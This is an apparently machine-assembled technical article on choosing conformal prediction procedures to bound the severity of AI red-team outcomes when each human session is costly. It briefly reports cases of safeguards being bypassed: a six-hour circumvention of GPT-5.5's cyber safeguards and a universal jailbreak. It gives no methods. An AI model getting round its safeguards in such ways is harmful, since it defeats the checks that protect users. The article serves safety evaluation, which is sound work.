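# Choosing between full, split and jackknife conformal procedures when each evaluation of an AI system costs human red-team hours

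## What a conformal guarantee says and what it costs in red-team hours

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical procedures for putting an error bound around a prediction. The user takes any predictor, checks it against a modest number of cases with known outcomes, and uses the errors to compute a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that the bound requires no assumptions about the predictor and very few about the data. A bad predictor gives a wide range, possibly an infinite one, but the range still contains the outcome with the chosen probability.

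A conformal guarantee requires a set of cases whose outcomes are already known. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a trained image classifier and sets aside a "moderate number" of fresh labelled images, 500 in its illustration. Getting 500 cases is far more work in red-teaming, where people attack an AI system on purpose to find its failures, than it is with images. Here, a session is one red-team exercise in which a person or team attacks the system under test (the AI system together with its safeguards) on one scenario and records the outcome. If a session takes six hours, 500 sessions take 3,000 hours of skilled work.

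### What a session costs

Red-team sessions take a lot of time because little of the work can be rushed. The attacker has to know the field, such as biology or computer security, and has to try things, see what the system does and adapt. Then someone competent has to judge how bad the result was.

Published figures for this effort use units that are hard to convert. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, citing the system card (the developer's own test report) for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, reports that a public bug bounty in 2026 ran to about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours (SecurityWeek says over 1,000). That averages about 36 seconds per attempt, far shorter than a session. At six hours each, 1,000 hours would cover 166 sessions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives a head count for an earlier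 public challenge, held over one week in February 2025, in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, or nearly 900 each.

Other accounts give calendar time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-team organisations tested the model for more than a month from 3 June 2026, using both human experts and automated methods. It gives a total for OpenAI's own automated attacks, over 700,000 GPU hours, but the month of work by the four organisations could be a few hundred human hours or many thousand. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluator received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November.

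The figure closest to the length of a single session comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. We can't infer an average from one success by one skilled team, but it makes six hours a believable length for a serious session.

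### A constructed example: forty sessions

The following invented example is also used in later sections. A team has run 40 six-hour sessions against one system, 240 hours in all. Each session ended with a human severity rating from 0 (no harmful output) to 100. Before each session, the team also had an automated test score for the scenario, which took almost no effort to produce. The team now has the automated score for a new scenario and wants a range that has a 90% chance of containing the severity rating a session on it would produce.

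The predictor in this example is a small statistical model, perhaps a straight line, that predicts severity from the automated test score. It is separate from the AI system under attack, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

### Score, exchangeability and marginal coverage

A score is a number that measures how badly an observed outcome fits the prediction, so a larger score means a worse fit. A common choice for a numerical outcome is the absolute error, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where x is what the team knows beforehand, y is the outcome and f is the predictor. If the predictor gives 30 and the session ends at 42, the score is 12. A team concerned only about outcomes more severe than predicted can use y − f(x) instead, which leads to an upper limit on severity rather than a range. The mathematics is the same for both scores.

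Cases are exchangeable if they are equally likely to have come in any order, so the next case is no different in kind from the earlier ones. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but cases can be exchangeable without being independent. If the team writes 41 scenarios on slips of paper and draws them from a hat without putting any back, the draws are not independent, but every order is equally likely. The cases are then exchangeable provided the attackers and the system also stay the same, which they may not in practice. OpenAI remarks that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over time, which is a reason to doubt that a fortieth session resembles a first.

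The permitted miss rate is α (alpha), so that α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. Writing C(x) for the range that the procedure returns, marginal coverage is the condition

P(next outcome lies in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

"Marginal" means averaged, and the probability here is averaged over both the calibration set and the next scenario. The calibration set is the labelled cases whose scores set the threshold, and a different 40 sessions would have given a different range. As for the next scenario, suppose three quarters of scenarios are easy to predict and the range always contains their outcome, but it does so only 60% of the time for the hard quarter, which a red team usually cares about most. The average is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the condition still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simplest score for classifiers tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

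### Why ranks are enough

The guarantee rests on a counting argument. Suppose the team fixed its predictor beforehand, without using any of the n calibration sessions.

1. Compute the n calibration scores, and add to them the score that the next session will produce. That makes n + 1 numbers, of which one is still unknown.
2. The sessions are exchangeable and the same fixed formula gives every score, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable as well.
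3. Sort them from smallest to largest. Leaving ties aside, the next score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks.
4. It therefore lands among the k lowest ranks with probability k/(n + 1).
5. To land there, it must have at most k − 1 calibration scores below it. That happens exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score, which the team already knows. This is the threshold.
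6. For coverage of at least 1 − α, k/(n + 1) must be at least 1 − α. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 40 calibration sessions and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 36.9, which rounds up to k = 37 and gives coverage of 37/41, or 90.2%. Taking 90% of 40 instead would select the 36th score and give coverage of 36/41, or 87.8%. The difference comes from the "+1" for the unseen session, which matters more when there are fewer sessions.

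Rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so Angelopoulos and Bates put the coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Whole-number severity ratings will often produce tied scores. The lower bound still holds with ties, but the upper bound then requires a small random tie-breaking step that most users skip.

The six steps do not depend on the shape of the severity distribution or the quality of the predictor, but they do treat all 41 sessions as still to be drawn. Once the team has a particular set of 40, the share of future outcomes inside its range (the realised coverage) is fixed. It may be above or below 90%, and with small sets it can be well below.

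### The fewest sessions that give any bound

The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k is no larger than n. Since n is a whole number, ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ ≤ n holds exactly when (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n. Multiplying out gives n + 1 − α(n + 1) ≤ n, hence α(n + 1) ≥ 1, and so

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With eight sessions and α = 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. By convention, the threshold is then set at infinity, so the range covers the whole scale from 0 to 100. This range is certain to be right but gives the team no information. At six hours a session, the minimum number of sessions for a finite threshold requires the following hours:

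| Coverage wanted | α | Fewest calibration sessions | Human hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9 | 54 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19 | 114 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 594 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 999 | 5,994 |

The 240 hours in the example are ample for 90% and enough for 95%, but far short of what 99% requires. Forty calibration sessions can support at most 40/41, or 97.6%. If the 1,000 hours of the Claude Fable 5 bounty had gone into 166 six-hour sessions, they could have supported at most 99.4%. A bound that fails once in a thousand sessions, based on session outcomes alone and with no further assumptions, would take one person about three years of full-time work. This is a hard limit of the method for rare and very severe failures, and a better predictor does not change it.

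With the minimum of nine sessions at 90%, the threshold is the largest score, so one freak session or careless severity rating can determine the width of every range the team issues. With 19 sessions, the threshold is the second largest score. With 40, it is the fourth largest, so three unusually high scores can lie above it without determining its value. The averaged guarantee is as good at nine sessions as at 40, but the extra 31 sessions, which take 186 hours, produce a threshold that would change little if the team repeated all the sessions.

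### The split procedure

The counting argument assumed a predictor that the team had fixed beforehand. It fails if the same 40 sessions serve both to fit the predictor and to calibrate it. A line fitted to 40 points passes closer to those 40 than to a 41st, so their scores come out too small and the next score is more likely than it should be to rank near the top. Split conformal prediction avoids this by keeping the two jobs apart:

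1. Divide the labelled sessions into a fitting part and a calibration part, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Fit the predictor on the fitting part only, and choose the score.
3. Compute the score of every session in the calibration part.
4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here n counts the calibration sessions alone.
5. For the next scenario, return every severity whose score would not exceed the threshold. With the absolute error as score, that is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

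For simplicity, Angelopoulos and colleagues present the procedure with two equal halves. In the example, this means 20 sessions for fitting and 20 for calibration, so k = ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = 19. If the 19th smallest score is 18 points and the line predicts a severity of 35 for a new scenario, the range for that scenario is 17 to 53.

Fitting that line took 120 of the 240 hours. Those hours may have narrowed the range, but the coverage guarantee did not depend on them, because it holds for any predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores that are random noise give valid sets, though the sets are too large to be useful. A straight line through one automated score does not need 20 sessions, and the split need not be equal. The team could fit on ten sessions and calibrate on 30. It could also calibrate on all 40 by taking a predictor from an earlier system's sessions or by reading the automated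 score directly as a severity. When each label takes this many hours, a crude predictor of that kind can beat a well-fitted one, but whether it does depends on how closely the automated score tracks what human attackers find.

### The usual ranking of the alternatives

Two older methods don't require setting sessions aside. For each possible severity, full conformal prediction adds the new scenario to the data as if that severity were its outcome, then refits the predictor on all 41 cases. It keeps the severities for which the new case's score ranks among the k lowest. The counting argument applies because the fit treats all 41 cases, including the new one, in the same way.

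The jackknife refits the predictor 40 times, leaving out a different session each time, and records each refitted predictor's error on the session left out. It then puts a margin based on those 40 errors around the prediction from all the data. Without some assumption about the predictor's stability, the resulting interval has no coverage guarantee. A later variant, the jackknife+, partly fixes this.

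Textbooks usually compare these procedures on accuracy and computing time. Split conformal needs a single fit, but it uses only part of the data to fit the predictor and the rest to set the threshold. The jackknife needs 41 fits in the example, 40 with one session left out and one with all of them. Full conformal, done naively with whole-number severities, needs 101 fits for every new scenario. The jackknife and full conformal use every session to fit the predictor, which tends to give narrower ranges when data are scarce. The usual advice is therefore to use split conformal when a fit is slow, full conformal when fits are fast and data are scarce, and the jackknife family in between. Angelopoulos and Bates call split conformal the most widely used version, which is unsurprising given that a fit can mean training a neural network.

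By that advice, a red team should hardly ever split its data. It has few sessions, each took most of a working day, and a computer fits a line to 40 points in well under a second. This conclusion is right in some settings and badly wrong in others, because "computing time" covers operations that require vastly different amounts of red-team time.

### Three costs in place of one

Textbook comparisons count model fits and take the labelled data as given. A red team has to account separately for human labels, refits, and new runs of the system under test.

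A label is the outcome of a session or a human verdict on one output. In the example, each label takes six hours. It can take much less time when a person only has to read and judge a saved output, and the figures in the table above would then be much more favorable.

Refitting means training a model again after adding or removing labelled cases. When that model is the small predictor, refitting uses results already on file, so the 41 fits of the jackknife or the 101 of full conformal add no human time to the 240 hours, and the ordinary advice still applies.

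A new run means putting the system under test through a scenario again. Some runs take computing time but no new red-team session. For example, when OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many forbidden requests), the company measured the attack's success rate on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, added mitigations and measured again. OpenAI reports that the rate fell from 10.0% to 0%. Other runs need a person to attack and a person to judge, so each one adds a label that takes the full number of red-team hours.

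Refitting can require more red-team hours when the refitted model is part of the system under test. Safeguards often include classifiers, models that watch for harmful requests or answers, and a developer may retrain these on what the red team found. That changes the system, so the old outcomes might no longer hold. The change can be large. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its system-level classifiers switched off, and the variant rarely refused the requests in one of its tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. For every request the early variant had answered, the recorded result would have been wrong for the updated variant.

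Refitting a line with one session left out takes a moment's computation, but retraining a safeguard without that session produces a system that nobody has yet attacked, and testing it on the omitted scenario may take another six hours. The formula for the range can be identical in both cases, so before comparing widths or guarantees, a team has to work out whether the procedure increases the number of labels, refits or runs of the system under test.

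## A fixed system and fifty human checks: the reliability level of 2026

Counting labels, refits and runs is quickest when a procedure refits nothing. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes such a method for AI systems that a user can query but not inspect. The method uses a set of checked answers to calculate one percentage, the reliability level, which estimates how often the system's most frequent answer to a question is acceptable. Checking a saved answer may take a minute, whereas a red-team session takes hours.

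### From ten answers to one number

The method has four steps:

1. Put each of n questions to the system K times. The main experiments used K = 10.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0", and rank the groups by frequency, breaking ties at random.
3. Go down the ranking to the first acceptable answer and record its rank. This rank is the score s, so s = 1 means that the most frequent answer is acceptable.
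4. Divide the number of questions with s = 1 by n + 1. The result is the reliability level.

The n + 1 comes from the conformal threshold, which is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If m of the n scores equal 1, the threshold is 1 as long as k ≤ m, which holds exactly when 1 − α ≤ m/(n + 1). So the reliability level is the highest coverage the user could have requested and still received only the top answer.

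Suppose a team does this with 50 questions. The system answers 500 times, which takes no human effort, and a reviewer reads the top answer to each question. If 47 of them are acceptable, the reliability level is 47/51, or 92.2%. At a minute per answer, the review takes 50 minutes. Recording the full score takes a little longer, because the reviewer must read further down the list wherever the top answer is wrong.

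Asking ten times makes the most common answer more stable, which helps only if the system gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win the vote. The reliability level also describes the ten-answer vote, and a product that shows users a single answer is a slightly different system. In Mouzouni's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the two differed by at most two percentage points.

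### Five benchmarks, five models

Mouzouni tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), open questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA), film recommendations (part of BigBench) and programming tasks (HumanEval). Each benchmark supplied up to 500 questions for calibration and the same number again for testing. All five models date from the first half of 2025, so the results describe an older generation of systems. The table gives reliability levels in percent, and its second column gives the number of calibration questions. The figures in brackets are one-sided 95% lower bounds on the true accuracy of the top answer.

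| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 500 | 94.6 (92.9) | 96.0 (94.5) | 89.8 (87.5) | 95.4 (93.8) | 93.8 (91.9) |
| MMLU | 500 | 83.4 (80.6) | 81.6 (78.7) | 66.5 (63.0) | 66.7 (63.2) | 77.8 (74.7) |
| TruthfulQA | 408 | 96.8 (95.3) | – | – | 85.3 (82.4) | 84.8 (81.8) |
| BigBench | 125 | 75.4 (68.9) | – | – | – | – |
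| HumanEval | 82 | 69.9 (61.4) | – | – | – | – |

No human reviewer took part in these experiments. The labels came from answer keys and unit tests, except on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers without seeing any reference answer. The highest figure in the table, 96.8%, comes from GPT-4.1 grading its own answers. On HumanEval, the grouping step already uses the unit tests, putting every program that passes into one group and sorting the failures by type of error, so a user without such tests could not form the ranking.

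Ten answers per question cost little, at most $84 for GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks by Mouzouni's figures. Stopping once one answer was clearly ahead did not reduce that cost. A rule that keeps the chance of picking the wrong front-runner below 5% cannot stop before the 53rd answer, even if all the answers agree, and the budget was 20. A looser rule without that assurance stopped after about ten answers on average, as many as the main experiments already used. Such a rule can reduce requests to the system but does not change the number of questions to label.

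### Why the choice of procedure disappears

No part of this method is trained on the labels. The score for question 17 depends only on the system's ten answers to it and on which of them are acceptable, so deleting question 18 or adding a question 51 would not change that score.

Under that condition split conformal, full conformal and the jackknife+ return the same set of answers. Each of them keeps a candidate answer y to the new question if y scores worse than fewer than k of the n labelled questions. The procedures differ only in how they compute the scores for this comparison:

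- Split conformal computes each labelled question's score once.
- Full conformal recomputes the n scores for every candidate y, but with nothing to refit they come out the same each time.
- The jackknife+ compares y with each labelled question in turn, using a score fitted without that question. Here, leaving the question out has no effect, so all n comparisons use the same score as the split procedure.

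Angelopoulos and colleagues define split conformal as full conformal with a score that ignores the labelled data, so the two are the same here by definition. Whatever their guarantees in general, all three procedures give identical sets in this case, so they all have the split guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage.

The practical gain is that every label can go to calibration. If the invented team had set aside 25 of its 50 questions for fitting, the highest coverage it could support with a finite threshold would be 25/26, or 96.2%. Using all 50 for calibration raises that limit to 50/51, or 98.0%.

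The team can lose this advantage without noticing. If it tries three prompts on the 50 labelled questions and keeps the one with the most correct answers, it has fitted the system to the labels, even though no one trained a model. Each question's score then depends on the results for the other 49, and the 50 results will tend to look better than the result on a new question. Adjusting the grouping rule or the number of samples after looking at the labels causes the same problem, so the team should settle such choices on other questions.

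The remaining choice, which score to use, mattered little in these tests. Mouzouni compared the rank with two scores that use the answers' frequencies, computing all three from the same samples. The largest difference was for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, where coverage ranged from 92.4% to 96.8%, and the score with the higher coverage also returned more answers per question.

### An estimate, with a separate lower bound

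The coverage guarantee applies to a level the user chose in advance. Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, calls such guarantees "pre-specified" and describes a variant of conformal prediction that relaxes them with e-values, an alternative to p-values for measuring evidence.

If the team had chosen 90% before checking any answers, k would be 46. The 46th smallest score is 1, so the procedure would return only the top answer. The 90% guarantee would hold in the usual sense, as an average that includes other sets of 50 questions for which the procedure would have returned more than one answer. If the team instead raises its claim to 92.2% after seeing 47 correct answers, it no longer has that guarantee, because the data used to choose the number are also the only evidence for it.

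Mouzouni calls the reliability level a point estimate, "not a lower bound". If p is the true accuracy of the top answer, the level averages np/(n + 1) over many calibration sets of n questions, which is slightly below p. But the level from any single set can exceed p. Mouzouni calculates that this happens 40–47% of the time with sets of 82 and 500 questions.

A team that needs a figure it can defend should use an exact binomial bound, which comes from the same count. The bound is the accuracy at which a result of 47 or more correct out of 50 would have only a 5% chance. Here it is about 85.2%, seven points below the reliability level. It requires the questions to be independent draws, a somewhat stronger assumption than exchangeability.

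The GPT-4.1 results show overshoots of this kind on two of the five benchmarks. On HumanEval, the calibration half gave a level of 69.9%, but the top answer was right on 64.6% of the test half. On MMLU, the figures were 83.4% and 79.8%. The MMLU test result was slightly below even the lower bound of 80.6%, although a result from 500 test questions also has sampling error. On the other three benchmarks, the test result was about one percentage point above the level.

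### Answers the system never gives

The simplest version of the guarantee assumes that, for enough questions, at least one of the system's sampled answers is acceptable, because the set can contain only those answers. This assumption fails on hard tasks. For 26.8% of the HumanEval test problems, none of GPT-4.1's 20 programs passed the tests, so no selection from them could reach 90% coverage.

Mouzouni deals with this by adding a flag, meaning "none of the sampled answers", at the end of each ranking. If the system answers B seven times and C three times, the flag comes third, and a threshold of 3 returns B, C and the flag. This weakens the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries the flag when the system produced none. On HumanEval, the sets contained a passing program 70.7% of the time, and counting the flag raises the figure to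 about 96%.

The flag doesn't help much in deciding which answers to distrust. When all ten answers agree, the ranking has one entry and the flag comes second. A threshold of 2 therefore flags every unanimous answer, including the correct ones. On the three benchmarks where the threshold for GPT-4.1 was 2, the flag appeared on 72–90% of the test questions.

The reliability level avoids the problem because a question that the system cannot answer counts as having a wrong top answer, which lowers the level. A team that only wants to know how often the top answer is right learns more from the level and its lower bound than from the sets.

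### Replacing the reviewer with an AI judge

If human verdicts are the expensive part, a team may want another AI model to give them. Mouzouni's objection is that a judge's bias doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose the judge's approval rate differs from the true accuracy by b on average. After N judged answers, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

b² + v/N,

where v is the variance of a single verdict. More answers reduce the second term but leave the first as it was.

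The measured biases were often large. GPT-4.1, used as a judge with one call per answer, approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark and the model being judged. On HumanEval, 64.6% of GPT-4.1's programs passed the tests, but the judge, which could not run the code, approved 91.5% of the programs. Repeating the call did not help much. On BigBench, a majority vote over up to 20 calls lowered the approval rate from 73.6% to 72.8%.

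Mouzouni also derives a break-even point. For scores without ties, conformal coverage with n labels exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), so conformal evaluation has the smaller error once this bound is less than the judge's bias. If the bias is five percentage points, that takes 20 labels. This number is of limited use because the rank score consists almost entirely of ties. On GSM8K, its coverage exceeded the 90% target by 5.6 points with 500 labels, compared with the formula's maximum of 0.2. Mouzouni also acknowledges that excess coverage and an error in estimated accuracy are different quantities.

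A more direct comparison sets the judge against the plain share of answers that a careful reviewer approves. With n human labels and true accuracy p, that share has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. It beats even a judge that has read unlimited answers once n exceeds p(1 − p)/b². Putting in the accuracies and biases that Mouzouni measured for single answers from GPT-4.1 gives:

| Benchmark | True accuracy | Judge's approval rate | Human labels needed to beat the judge |
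| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 64.6% | 91.5% | 4 |
| MMLU | 78.8% | 96.2% | 6 |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 98.6% | 24 |
| BigBench | 75.2% | 73.6% | about 730 |

On the first three benchmarks, half an hour of human review does better than any amount of automated judging. The judge appears to do better on BigBench because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections happened to cancel out, but its verdicts there matched the truth on only 60% of questions. With 125 test questions, its true bias could easily be several points larger than the measured 1.6. The team needs human labels to find out which row of the table matches its own case, so a judge can reduce the number of labels needed but can't replace them entirely.

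### From minutes to hours

Red-teaming with saved attack prompts closely resembles these experiments. The system can answer each prompt ten times at almost no cost, and a reviewer can judge the results in minutes. Sessions in which a person adapts to the system's replies are harder to repeat. Ten sessions on one scenario take 60 hours, ten on each of 50 scenarios take 3,000, and an attacker who has learned from the first session will not approach later ones in the same way. The procedure therefore has to omit the ranking step and use a score that a single session provides, such as how far the severity rating exceeds the automated test score.

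The three procedures are still equivalent after this change, provided that the team with 40 sessions uses the automated test score directly as its prediction. Using full conformal or the jackknife+ instead of the split procedure would not narrow the range or add to the 240 hours.

Mouzouni notes that calibration labels are reusable across systems. This is true of an answer key, which can be used to grade a new model's answers without further human work, but the outcome of a red-team session may no longer hold once the developer changes the system.

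The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that an adversary picks after seeing the calibration set, though red teams exist to study such attacks. Mouzouni places these questions outside the method's scope because exchangeability then fails. If safeguards held in 38 of 40 sessions, the level is 38/41, or 92.7%, with an exact lower bound of about 85%. Both figures apply to a further scenario drawn in the same way as the 40, not to an attacker who studies those scenarios and looks for a different weakness.

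The time each label takes matters most when tightening the bound. Mistral Small's top answer was right on 470 of the 500 GSM8K calibration questions. This is the same 94% as 47 out of 50, but the larger sample raises the lower bound from 85.2% to 91.9%. The 450 additional checks take seven and a half hours at a minute each, but would take 2,700 hours if each were a six-hour session.

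## How far one small calibration set can miss: tests in engineering and medicine

The marginal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, but the team collects only one and applies its threshold to every new scenario. If the sessions in that set happened to go as predicted, all the resulting ranges are too narrow.

### The distribution of realised coverage

We can calculate exactly how much split conformal prediction's realised coverage varies from one calibration set to another. The calculation assumes that no scores tie and that sessions are drawn independently from one unchanging source.

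1. Replace each calibration score by the share of all future scores that lie below it. A score larger than 70% of future scores becomes 0.7.
2. These shares are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n scores, so its share is the k-th smallest of n such uniform numbers.
4. A future outcome falls inside the range when its score does not exceed the threshold. The threshold's share is therefore the realised coverage.

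The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean, k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage.

With nine sessions and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score, so realised coverage is below 90% only if all nine shares are below 0.9, which has probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The chance that it is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The same calculation for larger sets, all with the ordinary 90% threshold, gives:

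| Calibration cases | Chance of realised coverage below 90% | Chance of realised coverage below 85% | Coverage reached with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 39% | 23% | 71.7% |
| 40 | 42% | 13% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 45% | 6% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 48% | under 0.1% | 88.4% |

More calibration data makes any shortfall in coverage smaller, but the chance of falling short of the 90% target rises towards one half, because the distribution of coverage becomes narrower and more symmetrical around 90%. The team with 40 sessions has a 42% chance of falling short of 90%, but only about a 3% chance of falling below 80%.

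### Twenty-nine sessions instead of nine

A team can ask for a stronger guarantee, that its own calibration set gives at least 90% coverage, with 95% confidence. This means that at most 5% of the calibration sets it might have collected would give less than 90% coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction can provide this kind of guarantee. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace the idea to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on "tolerance limits".

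Write δ (delta) for the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. Realised coverage is at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ if

P(at most n − k misses in n independent trials, each with miss rate α) ≤ δ.

The smallest n that can satisfy this uses the largest score as the threshold, so that k = n. The condition is then (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, 28 sessions give 0.9²⁸ = 0.052, which is just too high, and 29 give 0.047. The table compares these sizes with the minimum for any finite threshold, at six hours a session:

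| Coverage | Sessions for a finite threshold | Hours | Sessions for 95% confidence | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 54 | 29 | 174 |
| 95% | 19 | 114 | 59 | 354 |
| 99% | 99 | 594 | 299 | 1,794 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 5,994 | 2,995 | 17,970 |

At every coverage level, being 95% confident that realised coverage reaches the target takes about three times as many sessions as the ordinary rule. A team with 29 sessions that applies the ordinary 90% rule uses the 27th smallest score as its threshold, and has a 43% chance that realised coverage will fall below 90%. To get the 95% confidence, it must also set its threshold at the largest score, which makes its ranges wider.

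The 40 sessions in the running example leave some choice, provided that the team fixed its predictor beforehand and uses all 40 for calibration:

| Threshold | Average coverage | Confidence of at least 90% | Confidence of at least 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4th largest score (ordinary rule) | 90.2% | 58% | 97% |
| 3rd largest | 92.7% | 78% | 99% |
| 2nd largest | 95.1% | 92% | over 99% |
| Largest | 97.6% | 99% | over 99% |

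Only the largest score gives 95% confidence of 90% coverage, so one extreme session would again set the width of every range. Six more sessions, or 36 hours, would let the team use the second largest score instead.

The choice of formula also affects how many red-team hours are needed. Vovk gives a simpler but looser version of the theorem, which bounds the realised miss rate by α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A team that planned with it would need 170 sessions, or 1,020 hours, to get a finite threshold with 95% confidence of 90% coverage. The exact condition requires 174 hours for the same guarantee. Both versions remain valid when scores are tied, though ties can make the actual coverage higher than the formula gives.

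Pass-or-fail outcomes need a binomial confidence bound instead of a conformal set. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that Vovk's guarantee does not estimate a failure rate, because the procedure can achieve its coverage by returning trivial sets. Suppose the safeguards fail in one of 29 sessions and the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The largest score is 1, so the set for the next session contains both outcomes and is certain to be right whatever the failure rate. From the same 29 results, the team can calculate an exact binomial bound, which gives 95% confidence that the safeguards hold in at least 84.7% of such sessions.

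### A simulated engineering problem

Labels can also be slow to obtain in engineering. Engineers often replace a slow simulation, such as one of airflow over a wing, with a fast statistical approximation called a surrogate model, but each data point for checking the surrogate may need another slow simulation. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) studied how small calibration sets affect the coverage of such models.

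Their main test used artificial data. They drew the surrogate's absolute errors from a folded normal distribution (a bell curve with the negative half turned positive), set a 90% threshold, and calculated the realised coverage exactly. They repeated this 10,000 times with 1,000 calibration points and 10,000 times with 100. The results matched the Beta distribution at both sizes. With 100 points, they report that about 46% of the predictors had realised coverage below 90% and about 10% were below 86%. The marginal guarantee puts the average between 90% and 91% but doesn't describe this spread.

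The formula has already been proved, so this simulation illustrates it more than it tests it. The practical contribution is a replacement guarantee and free software to apply it. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the software finds the lowest rank k that achieves both, using the same reasoning as the choice among thresholds for the 40 sessions above.

The replacement widens the intervals, especially for small calibration sets. With 100 calibration points, 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage requires the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. For the normal errors in this test, this widens a typical interval by about 19%. With 1,000 points, the rank moves from 901 to 916 and the interval grows by about 5%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that a user who finds the intervals too wide can lower either the minimum coverage or the confidence. A red team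 might reasonably accept 80% coverage with high confidence, which the ordinary rule already provides with 40 sessions.

They also warn that calibration sets can be small even when the dataset is large. For example, an engineer who wants separate error bounds for different regions of an aircraft needs a threshold for each region, calibrated on that region's data. If the red team splits its 40 sessions equally among four types of attack, it has ten for each. The chance that realised coverage falls below 80% is then 11% for any one type and about 37% for at least one of the four.

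Testing the finished ranges on new cases is good practice, but it also requires labels. Suppose the team runs 20 more sessions, taking 120 hours, and 18 outcomes fall inside their ranges. From the exact binomial bound, the team can conclude only that realised coverage is at least 71.7%, with 95% confidence. Unless the team has reason to suspect that its sessions are not independent draws, it would benefit more from using those hours to enlarge the calibration set.

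### Ten, fifty and two hundred medical images

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the same effect on real data. They trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue from a public collection. The classifier had to identify each image as one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with cancer. They divided the remaining images into two parts. From one part they took many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, and they used the other to measure the realised coverage that each set produced, against a target of 90%.

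Average coverage was above 90% at all three sizes, as the theory requires. But 19% of the calibration sets with ten images gave the tissue classifier realised coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% (0.85¹⁰) predicted by the Beta formula. The formula gives a chance of about 11% for 50 images and about 1.5% for 200. Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappeared at 200 images.

They object to a common selling point of conformal prediction, that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. They accept that this is mathematically valid but argue that it misleads clinicians, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital using small sets would see 90% coverage in practice only if it kept recalibrating with fresh labelled cases. Real hospitals calibrate once, or rarely, and then use the same threshold for many patients, so the error from an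 unlucky set does not average out over later patients.

The marginal guarantee is true, but it gives the chance of success for the whole exercise of collecting a calibration set, computing a range and predicting one new outcome. That is the right quantity for someone who has yet to collect the data and will use the range once, or for an organisation that oversees many independent teams. If 100 red teams each calibrate on nine sessions, their coverage should average about 90%, although about 39 of them will be below that level and about 13 below 80%. A team that will use its threshold for months needs to know whether it is one of the 13, and it cannot learn that from the marginal guarantee.

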